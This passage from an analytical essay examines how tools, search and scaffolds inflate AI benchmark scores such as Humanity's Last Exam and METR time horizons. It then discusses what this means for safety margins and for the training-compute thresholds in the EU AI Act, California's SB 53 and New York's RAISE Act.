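Humanity's Last Exam is hard enough for such a comparison. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 disciplines. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported a score of 25.4% without tools. The company also published much higher scores:

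| Version and conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, no tools | 25.4% |
| Grok 4, with tools | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with tools | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with tools, text-only questions | 50.7% |

Grok 4 Heavy considers several hypotheses in parallel. The tools were the internet and Python, so the 13.2-point gain in the second row is not the effect of web access alone. Separating their effects would require one run with only Python and another with only the internet.

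A forecaster who mixes scores with and without tools gets the wrong slope. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best model scored 8.3% when the benchmark came out in January 2025. A straight line from there to Grok 4's score rises by 3.1 points a month if Grok 4 is tested without tools and by 5.5 points a month, almost 80% faster, if it is tested with them.

By 12 February 2026, the first line would have reached about 47% and the second about 78%. The best score that Live Science reported for that date was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The best score with tools in Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* was 55.0%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 53.4% there. Two points can't establish a trend, so the first line's accuracy is partly luck. But the second line was bound to be too steep, because part of its rise was a one-time gain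 from switching on the tools.

Test conditions can also decide whether a prediction came true. The benchmark's developers wrote at its launch that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. A system built by Zoom reached 53.0% with tools on 29 December, but the best score without tools was still 48.4% six weeks later.

Scores with tools have risen since then. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. The highest score in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* is 70.0%, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

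The gain from tools still varies widely:

| Model | No tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from the benchmark summary *Humanity's Last Exam*. Mythos Preview gained the fewest points of the three models, but tools removed the same share of its errors as of Grok 4's. These results don't suggest that the gain from tools fades in stronger models, though three models from three companies are weak evidence.

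The companies also ran their tests differently. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Zoom found no mention of filtering for Grok 4, so leaked answers may have raised its score with tools. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* also objects to xAI's charts for two mathematics contests, because they included results with Python for contests that people are meant to take by hand.

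### Tools in the main capability measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to capture a broad ability useful across many tasks. Epoch AI computes it from 59 benchmarks, including quizzes such as TriviaQA, web research tests such as DeepResearchBench, and tasks in which an agent operates a computer. Epoch gives no general rule about tools. For each benchmark, it uses a model's highest score across settings such as thinking time.

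Better search can therefore raise the index through the research tasks, and perhaps through quizzes if a developer reports a score obtained with tools. The index is still useful for comparing overall capability, but forecasters can't use it to tell how much of a rise came from better weights.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's capability by its "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agents always have tools, which they use through a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trying the model on a small set of tasks. It does not specify there whether the agents can search the web. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and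 cybersecurity, so search probably matters less than it does for Humanity's Last Exam.

The human experts generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Comparisons between models are less strict because METR can choose a different scaffold for each model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR used one scaffold for most models but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1.

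In January 2026, METR (2026) changed both its tasks and its testing software, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Retesting old models shows whether a jump in the estimates comes from the test or from the models. Retesting isn't always possible. Some of the old models were no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

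For the strongest agents, METR's tasks are now a bigger problem for forecasting than the tools are. METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Forecasters could separate progress in models from progress in tools and sources by testing every model twice, once with a fixed set of tools and saved documents and once with the best tools available at the time. Changes in the first score would show how the models had improved, and changes in the gap between the two scores would show what the tools and sources had added.

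### Early attempts to measure gains after training

In 2024, METR studied how much GPT-4 had improved after its initial training. It tested the model as an agent on 195 tasks, including programming, estimation problems and GPQA questions with web access:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 after initial training only, simple scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% |
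| The same model with METR's best scaffold | 38% |

The best scaffold added tools for web browsing, editing files and viewing images. The agent also proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. These changes together added eight points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

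METR concluded that outsiders may find it hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for agent work. It was cautious about the numbers because it had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, which exaggerates the differences between them, and had spent only a day or two getting the untuned model to work. On the other hand, it had only limited access to the model, and someone with the weights might have achieved more. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so extra software can also reduce capability.

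The study has no separate figure for web browsing because METR added it at the same time as the other tools. Developers have since moved much of this work into training, as xAI did with Grok 4. That fits METR's finding that training mattered more than the scaffold. This shift also makes gains from tools harder to forecast separately, because they now often come with a new model.

Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, which assesses risks from AI, tried to use the 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues to forecast how fast the gains from tools, scaffolds and extra training grow over time. They produced only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different techniques combine, and for direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of averages over many tasks.

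Fang and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence on combinations. But they compared models of different sizes, not search tools from different years, so their experiment does not show how fast m grows. Forecasters need that growth rate to know whether retrieval changes the slope of a trend.

### Safety margins

If tools can improve a released model in ways that nobody can forecast well, a developer can allow for this by adding safeguards early. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means adding safeguards at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. METR calls this a safety margin, and it is meant to cover improvements that the developer makes before its next round of tests and improvements that outsiders make, particularly if someone steals the weights.

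Suppose a model without tools would be dangerous if trained with 10²⁶ operations, and better tools could add as much capability before the next test as a fivefold increase in training compute. The developer should then add safeguards at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If its training compute grows fivefold a year, this margin brings the safeguards forward by a year. If the tools turn out to add little, users will have faced a year of unnecessary restrictions. Without the margin, a new tool could make a model dangerous between two tests.

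The margin also depends on what the test already includes. It has to cover the whole gain from search if the test was closed-book, but only later improvements to search tools if the test used the best ones available. In METR's results, someone who had tested GPT-4 straight after its initial training would have needed a margin of 33 points to allow for METR's best agent, while someone who had tested the June 2023 version would have needed eight.

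An average gain is a poor basis for a margin if the danger lies in one narrow task, because retrieval might add little overall but supply the one step that a model could not work out by itself. If developers release the weights, they also can't set a margin that covers only the period until the next test, because outsiders can keep adding tools for as long as they use the model.

### Compute thresholds in law

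Some laws use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Both state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

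Connecting a model to a datastore does not change its training compute, so it can't push the model over any of these thresholds. Training a model to search does count toward them, and California's total explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and adds retrieval that improves its MMLU score as much as multiplying training compute by 2.88 would. On that test, the system would match a plain model trained with 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. Even if the developer used another 3.3% of the original compute to train the model for retrieval, the total counted toward the threshold would be only 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is still below it.

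Something similar may already have happened with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold. In November 2025, a "heavy" version with tools scored 51.0% on the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4 Heavy had scored 50.7% four months earlier, and Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute to train. Tools explain only part of this, since training methods had also improved and both systems used extra computation to answer. On METR's software tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 54 minutes, about half Grok 4's.

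The EU law can also take retrieval into account, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the Act's criteria include the tools the model has access to. But this depends on officials noticing the model and examining it.

In California, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and a company could choose whether to count adding a search tool. The rule covers only models already above 10²⁶ operations. Even some flagship models may fall below that, since Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

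Often one company trains the model and another adds the datastore. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding retrieval uses far less, and often requires no training.

Training compute still has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't change when a publisher blocks a search tool. Lawmakers could account for retrieval by lowering the threshold. Dividing California's figure by five would give 2 × 10²⁵, still twice the EU's. But a lower threshold would also cover models that nobody connects to a search tool, and it would still miss small models with very good sources. A more precise rule would use a low compute threshold only to decide which models need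 testing, and base stricter duties on how those models perform with the tools their users are likely to have.
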